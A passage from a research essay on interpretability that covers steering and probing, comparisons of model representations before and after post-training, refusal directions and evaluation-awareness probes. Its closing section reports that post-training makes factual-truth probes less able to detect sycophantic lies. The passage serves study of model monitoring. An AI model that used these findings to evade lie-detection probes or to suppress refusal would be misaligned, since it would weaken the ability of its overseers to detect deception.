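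Reversing those signs improved ITI in 27 of 30 experiments. Half of the 30 aimed to strengthen a concept and half to weaken it. Gemma's truthfulness score was 0.71 without steering. Ordinary ITI left it at 0.71 when the aim was to raise it, and raised it to 0.75 when the aim was to lower it. ITI with the corrected signs raised it to 0.82 and lowered it to 0.65. Incorrect signs may be one reason earlier studies got such mixed results with ITI.

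### Why reading and steering come apart

The simplest reason is that a direction can include features that merely occur together with the concept. These features can help a probe detect the concept, but adding them to the activations changes the output in unintended ways. Tan and colleagues found that, for some concepts, such spurious biases substantially affected how well each input could be steered. The toy example of capital cities showed that steering with either the mean difference or logistic regression can disturb other features in this way.

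A clean direction can still fail to control the model's answer because of the *readout*, the computation that turns the model's representations into its answer. Adding a small push αv to the activation changes the output by roughly α(r·v), where r describes how strongly the later layers respond to each part of the activation. A probe's accuracy depends on how the activations are distributed, not on r. An accurate direction can therefore have r·v close to zero, so that a small push along it barely changes the output.

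A readable direction can also have a negative r·v, so that adding it pushes the answer the opposite way. Suppose that two attention heads, a and b, both output +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and that later layers compute the answer from 3b − a. True statements score 3 − 1 = 2 and false ones −3 + 1 = −2, so the model answers correctly, and a probe on either head classifies every statement correctly. If we add 2 to head a on a false statement, its output rises to +1 and the score becomes −3 − 1 = −4, making the model more confident that the statement is false. Observing the model on ordinary text would never reveal the minus sign, because the two heads always agree there. It is unknown whether real inverted heads work like this. Torop and colleagues regard the response of later heads as a symptom of the inversion, not an explanation for it.

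Large pushes cause a different problem, because they take activations outside the range the later layers were trained on. ITI moves each selected head's output by 15 to 20 standard deviations, further than any ordinary text would, although each head contributes only a small part of the residual stream. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows mathematically that an extreme push leaves the prompt with almost no influence, so the model keeps producing the few tokens that the added vector favours. This happens because the model rescales its activation to a standard size before scoring the next token. If the original activation h has length 50 and the added vector αv has length 500, then h + αv points within six degrees of v whatever the prompt was. In the paper's experiments, the probability of words related to the concept rose at moderate strengths and then fell again, and steering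 reduced overall performance at every strength.

### Successful steering and normal use

In a well-controlled experiment, *Hidden Commitment* (2026) successfully steered which of two source documents a Qwen model based its answer on. A linear probe could read the choice from the model's activations. Without steering, the model used the second document in 51.5% of cases. Steering along the probe's direction raised this to 74.7%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 32.2%. A matched random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. In a Gemma model, steering changed the source in only 28 of 960 cases, though almost always as predicted.

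The random control makes it very likely that the direction has a specific effect on the choice of document, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to choose. Steering shows what the later layers do when a researcher changes the activation. For the model to use the direction normally, it must also set this part of the activation itself, and its answer must depend on it. In an extreme case, adding the vocabulary vector for the word "true" to a model's last activation would make the model call every statement true, but this would reveal nothing about how it judges statements. The same doubt applies to Marks and Tegmark's interventions, in which a direction for probable text also made the model call false statements true.

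Zou and colleagues recommend two further tests. One is erasure, which means removing the direction and checking whether performance drops. The other is to remove the concept completely, put only the direction back and check whether performance recovers. In their experiment on pleasant and unpleasant situations, a direction they call the "prompt difference" was accurate and steered the model well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The model may have had another copy of the information, or it may not have needed this direction.

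A failed attempt at steering doesn't show that a direction is unused either. In the example with two heads, adding to head a moves the answer the wrong way because the later layers use that head's output.

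## Why and how are representations compared before and after alignment?

Suppose a base model labels every statement containing "not" as false, while its post-trained version labels such statements correctly. Post-training may have taught the model how negation works. Or the base model may already have represented which statements were true, and post-training only changed how the model uses that representation to answer. We can't tell which from the answers, because they are the same in both cases. A better prompt might get correct answers from the base model, but if it doesn't, we still don't know whether the model lacks the concept or has it but doesn't use it when answering.

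The difference matters when developers train a model to stop doing something. A model that refuses to explain how to make explosives may have lost the knowledge, or may have kept it and learned to refuse. But most research on post-training has evaluated only outputs, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*.

### From one model to two

Probes can avoid this problem. If a researcher can read a concept from the activations without relying on the answer, they can make the same measurement before and after post-training. This argument needs several premises, and the earlier findings support some of them much better than others.

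The best-supported claim is that these concepts can be read at all. Linear probes recover the truth of simple statements, the contents of the squares on an Othello board and the task that a prompt demonstrates. There is weaker evidence that a probe's reading can differ from the model's answer. For example, misleading prompts made UnifiedQA's answers less accurate but not the probe's readings. This evidence is weaker because many disagreements between probes and outputs turned out to be differences in confidence.

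The probe also has to measure the same concept in both models, which the earlier findings don't guarantee. A probe trained on affirmative statements picks up a mixture of general truth and the polarity-sensitive direction. If post-training changed the balance between the two, the probe's accuracy on negated statements would change even though truth stayed readable. Probes trained on one kind of truth also failed on sycophantic lies. A comparison based on statements about cities therefore supports a conclusion about such statements, but perhaps not about honesty in general.

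A change in a concept can explain a change in behaviour only if the model uses the concept. The edited Othello boards provide good evidence of this for board state, and the function vectors do for tasks. The evidence for truth is weaker, because a direction for probable text also made a model call false statements true. Without good evidence that the model uses a concept, a comparison can still show that post-training changed a readable pattern, but the pattern may have nothing to do with the new behaviour.

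Finally, the measurement has to be the same before and after alignment. Chat models normally receive text wrapped in special markers that a base model has not learned to use, so comparing each model in its usual format would mix the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. Laubrock (2026) therefore gave both models the same plain prompt for the main comparisons in *Represented but misread*. Laubrock also excluded conditions from the statistical tests if a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two permitted answers, because a preference between two words is weak evidence of a model's answer when the model is unlikely to produce either.

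### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. A base model can continue many kinds of text, including helpful answers, and on this view alignment mostly selects the helpful kind.

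If this is right, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without any preference training. On 300 test prompts, people judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. This shows that a strong base model needs little data to give good answers. It is only indirect evidence about what changed inside the model, because the study compared outputs.

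Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have also mostly argued from models' outputs. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance in mathematics, coding and other areas kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, and they call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that superficial changes to a base model were enough to make it safer and less toxic, but left a gap on mathematics problems and TruthfulQA. Neither result shows that post-training adds new concepts, since a model can also improve by making better use of the concepts it already has.

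Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the original proposal leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Supporters also differ on whether "superficial" means that alignment needs little data, changes few parameters, or can be achieved by prompting alone. The paper offers a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a result.

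According to Laubrock, the hypothesis implies that post-training should leave a model's internal states largely intact and change how the model turns them into an answer. A probe trained on the base model should then still work on the post-trained model. The changes need not be confined to the last layers, because a model could set the format in an early layer and process everything differently in later layers. A new direction for refusal wouldn't clearly refute the hypothesis, since refusal could count as a capability or as a format.

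### What could have changed?

Post-training could affect a concept in at least five ways. The table shows how to tell them apart, assuming all probes use the same controls and test data.

| What post-training did | Base model's probe, tested on the post-trained model | New probe, trained on the post-trained model | Further measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved the concept | As accurate as before | As accurate as before | Steering with the base model's direction still works |
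| Moved its direction | Less accurate | As accurate as before | The old and new directions have a lower cosine similarity |
| Weakened the concept | Less accurate | Less accurate | The classes are closer together relative to their spread |
| Added a new concept | The base model yields no accurate probe | Accurate | A crosscoder finds a feature only in the post-trained model |
| Changed the readout | As accurate as before | As accurate as before | The answers change, and exchanging activations or layers shows where |

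The table needs both probe columns because a retrained probe can be just as accurate after the direction has changed. Suppose that true and false statements lie at (1,0) and (−1,0) in the base model, and at (0,1) and (0,−1) in the post-trained one. A newly trained probe classifies them perfectly in each model, so comparing the two accuracies reveals no change. The base model's probe, (1,0), gives every statement in the post-trained model a score of 0. The effect on the model's answers depends on the later layers. The answers stay the same if those layers now use the second coordinate, but if they still use the first, the model can no longer distinguish true statements from false ones.

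Several of these changes can occur together, and in different parts of the prompt. The activations at a statement's own words may stay the same while those at the end of the prompt change. Du and colleagues computed their truth direction at the last token of a prompt that asks for "TRUE" or "FALSE", where the activation may already encode the answer the model is about to give. Laubrock used texts by humans and AI systems, and trained probes on activations from both the text itself and the last position. This makes it easier to distinguish a change in the representation from a change in its readout.

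### Why the coordinates match

Comparing vectors from two networks normally makes no sense, because the axes of activation space are arbitrary. Rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate would give the same outputs from completely different activations. Two models that start from different random weights therefore have unrelated coordinates. But a post-trained model starts as an exact copy of the base model, so every direction initially has the same role in both, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little.

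Researchers can check how far this still holds after training. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Yifan Zhou (2026) used half of the prompts to find the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. Applying this rotation to the other half hardly changed the main effect in an experiment that exchanged layers between the models (1.609 without the rotation, 1.615 with it). So the two models share coordinates, although individual directions may still have moved within them. Laubrock used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. This measure can't establish shared coordinates by itself, because rotating one model's activations doesn't change the result. As a more direct check, Laubrock assembled models from layers of both checkpoints and found that they still produced fluent text.

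Models from different families need a learned map between their activations. If h′ = Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, because adding v to h adds Av to h′. A probe w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw instead, so that it gives the same score as before:

((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) transferred probe vectors and steering vectors between three model families, using a different rule for each kind. Probes kept most of their accuracy, while steering with the mean difference lost more of its effect in most pairs. Successful probe transfer therefore does not guarantee that steering will transfer. Researchers usually assume that the map A between a base model and its post-trained version is close to the identity, and use both kinds of vector unchanged.

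### How high is a high cosine?

Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. We can rotate the axes so that one direction is (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the cosine equal to the other direction's first coordinate. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each is 1/d on average. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

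This scale makes even small cosines look large, and it overstates their significance for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions. In one of Laubrock's comparisons, using a model with about 4,000 dimensions, 95% of random reference directions had an absolute cosine of at most 0.43, roughly what one would expect in a space of 20 dimensions. A reference point at the top of the scale also helps, such as the cosine between two directions fitted to different samples of data in the same model.

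*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows why it matters how far a cosine is from both 0 and 1. It compares probe directions for whether a model is being evaluated across training stages of the Olmo models. The directions after SFT, DPO and reasoning training had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with them in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. A cosine of 0.72 is far higher than random directions would give, but it is also an angle of 44 degrees, compared with less than 4 degrees between the later stages. The paper concludes that post-training stabilises a direction that the base model already has, which seems fair, though post-training also changed the direction considerably.

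A concept can become harder to read from a model's activations even when its direction stays the same. The cosine between the directions before and after post-training doesn't detect this, because it doesn't depend on the distance between the class means. Suppose the class means lie at +1 and −1 along a direction, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A threshold at zero then classifies 84% of statements correctly. If post-training moves the means to +0.1 and −0.1 and the noise stays the same, the cosine is still 1, but accuracy falls to 54%.

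The readout can also change while the direction v stays the same. In the notation used earlier for steering, a change in the later layers' response r can turn r·v from positive to negative. Even with the same readout, a small change in direction can reverse the effect of a push. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44) have a cosine of about 0.9. If the later layers respond along r = (1, −3), a push along the old direction changes the output by 1, while an equal push along the new one changes it by 0.9 − 1.32 = −0.42, because of the small second component.

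Low cosines are ambiguous too, as the comparison of truth probes by Mahalanobis cosine similarity showed.

### Transferring probes and steering vectors

Probe transfer directly tests whether a direction still separates the classes after post-training. Du and colleagues train a probe on the base model's activations, test it on the post-trained model's activations, and compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the post-trained model. They train on five datasets and test on a sixth, so the transferred probe is tested on a new topic as well as a new model.

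If all the activations have shifted in one direction, a probe trained before the shift may put every statement on the same side of its threshold, even though its direction still separates the classes. Laubrock removes such shifts by standardising each model's activations with that model's own mean and spread. He also transfers probes both ways and averages the loss. The test is uninformative when the classes are so well separated that almost any similar direction classifies them perfectly, because a moderate change in direction then doesn't change the score.

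Steering transfer asks whether the base model's direction still changes the post-trained model's output. Du and colleagues add it to the post-trained model's activations and compare the effect with that of the post-trained model's own direction. With P⁻ for the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" on false statements, and P̃⁻ for the same quantity after steering, they compute

IE (false to true) = (P̃⁻ − P⁻) / (1 − P⁻)

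This resembles Marks and Tegmark's measure but uses a different scale. A value of 1 here means complete confidence in "TRUE", whereas on their scale it means as much confidence as the model has in true statements. The invented example scores 0.85 on their scale and 1.19/1.6 = 0.74 on this one, so the two studies' numbers are not directly comparable.

### Exchanging activations and layers

Activation patching works between models as well as between prompts. Both models process the same prompt, and activations from one model, the donor, replace those of the other, the recipient. If the recipient scores 1 on some measure, the donor scores 3 and the patched recipient scores 2.5, the patch has transferred (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 75% of the difference.

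If the base model's activations work when patched into the post-trained model, the post-trained model's later layers can still read the old representation. If the post-trained model's activations fail in the base model, post-training has probably produced something that the base model's later layers can't read. A successful patch shows where the difference between the models is at that layer, but not where it arose, because by the middle of the network the final positions have already collected information from the rest of the prompt.

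Exchanging the activations at every position amounts to joining the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other, which researchers call *model stitching*. Yifan Zhou used it to test whether changes in the upper layers work independently of changes below. He ran a base model and a post-trained version on the same prompt until they preferred different next tokens, then measured by how much each combination of layers favoured the post-trained model's token over the base model's. Write Y(U, L) for this margin, with lower layers U and upper layers L from the base model (B) or its descendant (D). Then

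Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Each Δ measures the effect of installing the new upper layers, one on top of the old lower layers and the other on top of the new ones. If C is near zero, the new upper layers have about the same effect in both cases. The table gives results in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| Post-trained model | Δ_B | Δ_D | C |
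|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for mathematics, the upper layers raised the odds of the new token about 31-fold even when given activations from a model without that training. The upper layers of the instruction-tuned models had much less effect without their own lower layers. Measuring only Δ_D would show a large effect in both cases and hide this difference. The size of C depends partly on the choice of token, since it was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements.

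A controlled experiment in the same paper shows that models can learn to produce the same responses while dividing the computation differently between their layers. Zhou fine-tuned copies of a base model to give identical responses in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. Some copies learned to respond to ordinary instructions, and others to invented codes such as "DAX". All of them used the right format at least 99.8% of the time, but C was higher with the invented codes in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B.

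Stitching and patching create combinations that never occur in normal use. Laubrock found that some stitched models performed better or worse than both of their source models, so a stitched model's score isn't always enough to determine what each source model contributed.

### Searching for changes without choosing a concept

All these methods require the researcher to pick a concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders can help to find changes that nobody thought to look for. One can train an autoencoder on the base model and check how well its dictionary reconstructs the post-trained model's activations. A *crosscoder* learns a single dictionary for both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the reconstruction as

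h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

Feature j has the same strength fⱼ in both models but a separate vector in each, dⱼ(base) and dⱼ(chat). If the length of dⱼ(base) is near zero and that of dⱼ(chat) isn't, chat training appears to have added the feature.

Minder and colleagues showed that many such features are artefacts. The standard training method keeps features sparse with a penalty of fⱼ(|dⱼ(base)| + |dⱼ(chat)|). This penalty can shrink the base model's vector to zero when that model represents the concept only weakly. The method can also split one concept into two features. If both models represent the concept with the same vector d, the penalty for one shared feature is f(|d| + |d|) = 2f|d|, which equals the total penalty of f|d| + f|d| for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. The method may therefore produce a feature that appears specific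 to the chat model even though the base model also represents the concept.

Minder and colleagues tested for this by measuring how well a supposedly chat-only vector explains the base model's activations. In the Gemma 2 2B models, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features chat-only, and most of them failed the test. A different method, which keeps only the most active features instead of penalising length, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only features included several for refusal and one for false information from the user.

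They also tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct held at least as much information about chat behaviour as its dictionary did. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and a comparison using plain prompts leaves out these markers.

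Even a genuine chat-only feature may not be a new concept. Because both models share fⱼ, one feature can't represent a concept that becomes active on different texts after training, and the crosscoder may represent the new pattern as a separate feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this case from a concept learned in post-training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models with different architectures and modifies it to find features exclusive to one model.

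Crosscoders also assume that features are directions, so they may split up a concept like the days of the week, which lie on a circle. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) instead groups activations into clusters that can be curved and have several dimensions, then compares the clusters between training stages. In the Tulu 3 models, the largest shift occurred between the base model and SFT.

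## Which directions survive post-training, and which move?

In the models compared so far, the direction that separates true statements from false ones hardly changes during post-training, while the direction associated with refusing a request changes a lot. Du and colleagues found this contrast by comparing models on factual knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence. They mainly used three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only, and the *instruct* version that the developer released after full post-training.

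The SFT versions come from separate training runs on Tulu, an open collection of example conversations, so they aren't intermediate stages between the other two. Because each base model has two independently trained versions, differences between those versions don't show what preference training adds to SFT.

### Factual knowledge

To find where the models use factual knowledge, Du and colleagues patched activations between pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Each prompt contained four labelled examples and asked whether the final statement was true or false. For each patch from the true statement into the false one, they measured

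log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

They repeated this for every layer and token position and averaged over the pairs. The averages show where a patch pushes the answer towards "TRUE". Three positions stood out: the city, the country and the last token of the prompt.

In the Llama family, the base model's map correlated with those of the post-trained versions at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. In the Mistral family, the correlations were at least 0.97, except that the SFT version's map for negated Spanish translations correlated with the base model's at −0.08. That version gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements, so a patch could change little, and the test had only 15 pairs.

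One of the seven datasets contained facts from the Tulu training data. GPT-4o extracted these facts and altered them to make false versions. The correlations on this dataset were above 0.99, so the similarity also holds for facts that appeared in the fine-tuning data.

Part of this similarity is inevitable. In the earliest layer, replacing "Seattle" with "Paris" turns the false statement into the true one, so the output of any model that can do the task will change. In the last layer, the answer depends only on the final token. Du and colleagues also set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero before computing the correlations, which therefore mainly measure whether the few influential places coincide. Even so, some places differed by as much as half the scale. Comparison with a map from an unrelated model would show how much of the 0.98 correlation comes from shared ancestry.

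Patching activations between models is more informative. When Du and colleagues patched the base model's activations into a post-trained model, the answer almost always changed as intended. The reverse patch often failed. They conclude that the base model's representations of knowledge still work after post-training, but that post-training also develops new ones. They show these results as heat maps without success rates, so the exact failure rate is unclear. The failures also don't show that post-training added new representations of knowledge, because the patched activations may also reflect how the model is preparing to answer.

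### The truth of simple statements

For truth, Du and colleagues took the mean difference between activations on true and false statements from five topics and tested it as a probe on another topic. The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes from each instruct model and from its base model, both tested on the instruct model's activations.

| Test topic | Llama, own probe | Llama, base probe | Mistral, own probe | Mistral, base probe |
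|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Animals | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 93.2 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

The base model's probe was slightly more accurate on average than the instruct model's own. This difference probably isn't important, since a mean-difference probe isn't optimised for accuracy and these probes were also tested on a new topic. The results for the Llama SFT version look the same. Du and colleagues left out the Mistral SFT version because it performed no better than guessing, so the evidence comes from three post-trained models.

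Steering also transferred from the base models to the instruct models. On a scale where 1 means complete confidence in the opposite answer, steering the Llama instruct model with its own direction had an effect of 0.62 to 0.88, depending on the topic. Steering it with the base model's direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90, and the two effects differed by at most 0.04 on any topic. For Mistral, the largest difference was 0.02.

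The Llama base model's probe classified city statements with 81.1% accuracy from the base model's own activations and 95.9% from the instruct model's. The direction carried over, but post-training seems to have moved true and false city statements further apart along it, or at least put more of them on the correct side of the probe's threshold. For Mistral, the probe's accuracy barely improved, from 93.8% to 95.8%.

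A more serious limitation is that all six topics use only affirmative statements, which yield a mixture of the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions. That mixture remained after post-training, but the model's handling of negation could have changed without affecting any number in the table. Du and colleagues included negated statements in their patching experiments, and those statements could be used to test this.

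Du and colleagues also leave it unclear which prompts they used to extract the direction. The main text describes prompts with four examples and a request for a verdict, while the appendix describes bare statements. If the prompts requested a verdict, the probes may have picked up the answer the model was about to give. A base model and the models trained from it would presumably share a direction for choosing between two words, even if post-training had changed how they represent truth.

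### Mechanisms that fine-tuning strengthens

There is similar evidence for world state. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how LLaMA-7B tracks which object is in which box in a short text. Versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic did this more accurately. They used largely the same attention heads as the original, and inserting their activations into the original model made it more accurate too, so fine-tuning had apparently strengthened an existing mechanism. This is one task in one small model from 2023, and arithmetic training is very different from alignment training, but it shows that behaviour can improve without a new mechanism.

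Du and colleagues report that Panickssery and colleagues found similar steering vectors for multiple-choice questions in the base and chat versions of Llama 2.

These comparisons all start from a concept or task that a researcher chose. Kissane and colleagues (2024) checked more broadly in *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders on base models and found that these could usually reconstruct the chat models' activations too. If post-training had replaced most of a model's features, an autoencoder that had learned the old ones should have reconstructed the new activations poorly.

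A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss small but important changes. Suppose that a dictionary accounts for 95% of the variance in the base model's activations and that post-training adds a feature worth 1% of the variance. Missing the new feature would lower the figure only to about 94%, but the feature could still determine whether the model answers or refuses. Minder and colleagues used crosscoders to find chat-only features of this sort, including several for refusal.

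Post-trained models tend to be overconfident compared with base models. One suspected cause is a handful of *entropy neurons* in the last layer, which make the model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first. Du and colleagues picked the ten neurons in each model that best fit this description. In five comparisons between a base model and a post-trained version, eight to ten of these neurons were the same in both, with nearly identical weights. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

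The measurements don't fully support that conclusion because they compared the neurons' output weights, not their activations. A neuron with unchanged output weights will still make a model more confident if earlier layers activate it differently.

### The refusal direction

Chat models refuse some requests, and *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) traces this behaviour largely to one direction. It is calculated in the same way as a truth direction, by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean activation for harmful ones. Adding it to the activations makes a chat model refuse requests it would normally answer.

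*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), also by Kissane and colleagues, reports that base models refuse some harmful requests, even though nobody has trained them to refuse, and that researchers can extract a refusal direction from them. In Du and colleagues' tests, the Llama base model refused 21% of harmful requests when the prompt was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Presumably its training data included enough conversations of this kind for it to continue one as the assistant would.

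Du and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from each model using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then added it while a model answered harmless requests, and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase from a list of stock refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests refused. The Llama test set contained 100 requests.

| Model answering | No steering | Own direction | Base model's direction |
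|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B, chat | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 2 | 75 | 9 |

In the three fully post-trained models, the base model's refusal direction had far less effect than each model's own. The cosine similarity between the Llama base model's direction and those of its descendants was also very low. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's has "limited forward transferability".

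The Llama SFT model doesn't fit this summary. The base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model itself. Du and colleagues call this abnormal. They suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse in general, and that the preference training behind the instruct model may have reduced this tendency. The second suggestion is speculative, because the instruct model wasn't trained from this SFT model.

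The SFT model's refusal direction made the instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests. So two different training programmes, starting from the same base model, produced refusal directions that are nearly interchangeable in this test.

The way the directions were chosen complicates the Llama comparison. Du and colleagues tried every layer and token position and kept whichever worked best. All three Llama directions came from layer 11, but the base model's came from the fourth token from the end of the prompt, the SFT model's from the second from the end, and the instruct model's from the last. The base model's prompts also used a plain "User" and "Assistant" layout, while the others used their official chat formats. Some of the difference between the Llama directions may therefore come from token position or prompt format. These can't explain all of it, because the Qwen and Gemma directions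 came from the same layer and position before and after post-training, and transfer was still poor.

A more basic problem is that the recipe may not extract the same concept from both models. The Llama instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests without steering, so subtracting the averages compares requests it refuses with requests it answers. The base model answered most requests of both kinds, so its direction mainly reflects what harmful requests have in common, and only partly refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites other researchers' finding that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Contrasting refused with answered requests within the base model would make the comparison between the models fairer.

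The length of the vector may matter too. Du and colleagues added each direction at its natural length, and a base model that distinguishes the two kinds of request less sharply would yield a shorter vector. Repeating the test with vectors of equal length would separate the effect of length from that of direction.

Refusal directions transfer better from the instruct model to the base model than the other way round. Kissane and colleagues found that a refusal direction from an instruct model also produces refusals in the base model. Factual knowledge showed the reverse pattern, since the base model's activations worked in the post-trained model, but the post-trained model's activations often failed in the base model. A small example shows how a refusal direction can transfer only from instruct to base. Suppose the base model yields the refusal direction (0,1) and the instruct model yields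 (1,0). If the base model's later layers respond along (1,1), a push along either direction has the same effect in the base model. If post-training changes the response to (1,0), only the instruct model's direction works in the instruct model.

On this account, the base model could already refuse in response to the direction that the instruct model later used. Post-training would then have changed which requests activate that direction and stopped the model from responding to the other direction. Together, these would be a large change to an ability the base model already had.

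### Does the training method matter?

Du and colleagues used models that different organisations had trained in different ways, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the training method. Nguyen and colleagues trained their own. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and taught each to refuse harmful requests by three methods:

- ordinary SFT on example answers;
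- SFT on answers that begin with written reasoning about whether the request is safe;
- odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains a model to imitate the preferred answer in a pair while making the rejected one less likely.

They extracted a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of prompts and compared the directions by cosine similarity. In all three model families, each of the three post-training methods moved the direction away from the base model's and from those the other two produced. This supports Du and colleagues' conclusion, and here differences between developers can't explain the result.

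The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning, again in all three families. In Gemma, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions was still between 0.72 and 0.8 in the later layers. In Llama and Qwen, the strength of the signal relative to the typical size of an activation peaked between layers 22 and 30 after SFT or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning.

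Nguyen and colleagues take this to suggest that training on reasoning installs a distinct pathway for refusal. A more mundane possibility is that the model's activations on the prompt carry less information about refusing because it now reasons before giving its decision, even if the decision works in much the same way. Reading the direction at the end of the reasoning would help to tell these explanations apart.

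The training data also differed. The two SFT methods used 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were harmless, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset because it needs pairs of answers. This makes the similarity between ordinary SFT and ORPO more striking, but the data could also explain the remaining difference between them. All the training runs used the same random seed. Without a second SFT run on the same data with a different seed, we don't know how far apart two refusal directions would be by chance.

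### Factual truth and sycophantic lies

The truth direction for simple statements survived post-training, but its relation to another kind of truth changed. Ying and colleagues trained probes on fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements, separately in base and chat models, and tested them on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its original answer for the one the user prefers.

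In the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. In the base models, probes trained on sycophantic lying also transferred better to factual statements, and the two kinds of probe had more similar directions. A third Llama model and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. The finding is more secure than most in this area because it holds across several models, including one with 70 billion parameters, while other studies rarely go beyond 9 billion.

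If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for lies and honest answers, an AUROC of 0.74 means that the averages of the two groups are 0.91 standard deviations apart. At 0.62 the gap is 0.43 standard deviations, and at 0.59 it is 0.32. By this measure, post-training removed between half and two thirds of the separation along the factual direction. Even before post-training, a detector with an AUROC of 0.74 would have missed many lies.

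This is compatible with Du and colleagues' results, because they tested whether the direction for simple facts stays the same from one model to the next, while Ying and colleagues tested how well the factual direction separates sycophantic lies from honest answers within each model. As an example, suppose the first coordinate is factual truth in both models, so the probe for simple facts is always (1,0), and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

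| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| True minus false statements | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Honest minus sycophantic answers | (0.9, 3) | (0.4, 3) |

Du and colleagues found that the base model's factual probe still works well in the chat model, but Ying and colleagues found that the same probe is less reliable on sycophantic lies in the chat model. Sycophancy remains just as readable in practice, because a probe trained on it can use the second coordinate.

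Post-training moved one concept relative to another, which stayed in place. This limits what the survival of a truth direction implies for lie detection. A developer could confirm that a probe trained on facts still classifies facts after post-training, but miss that it had become worse at detecting sycophancy.

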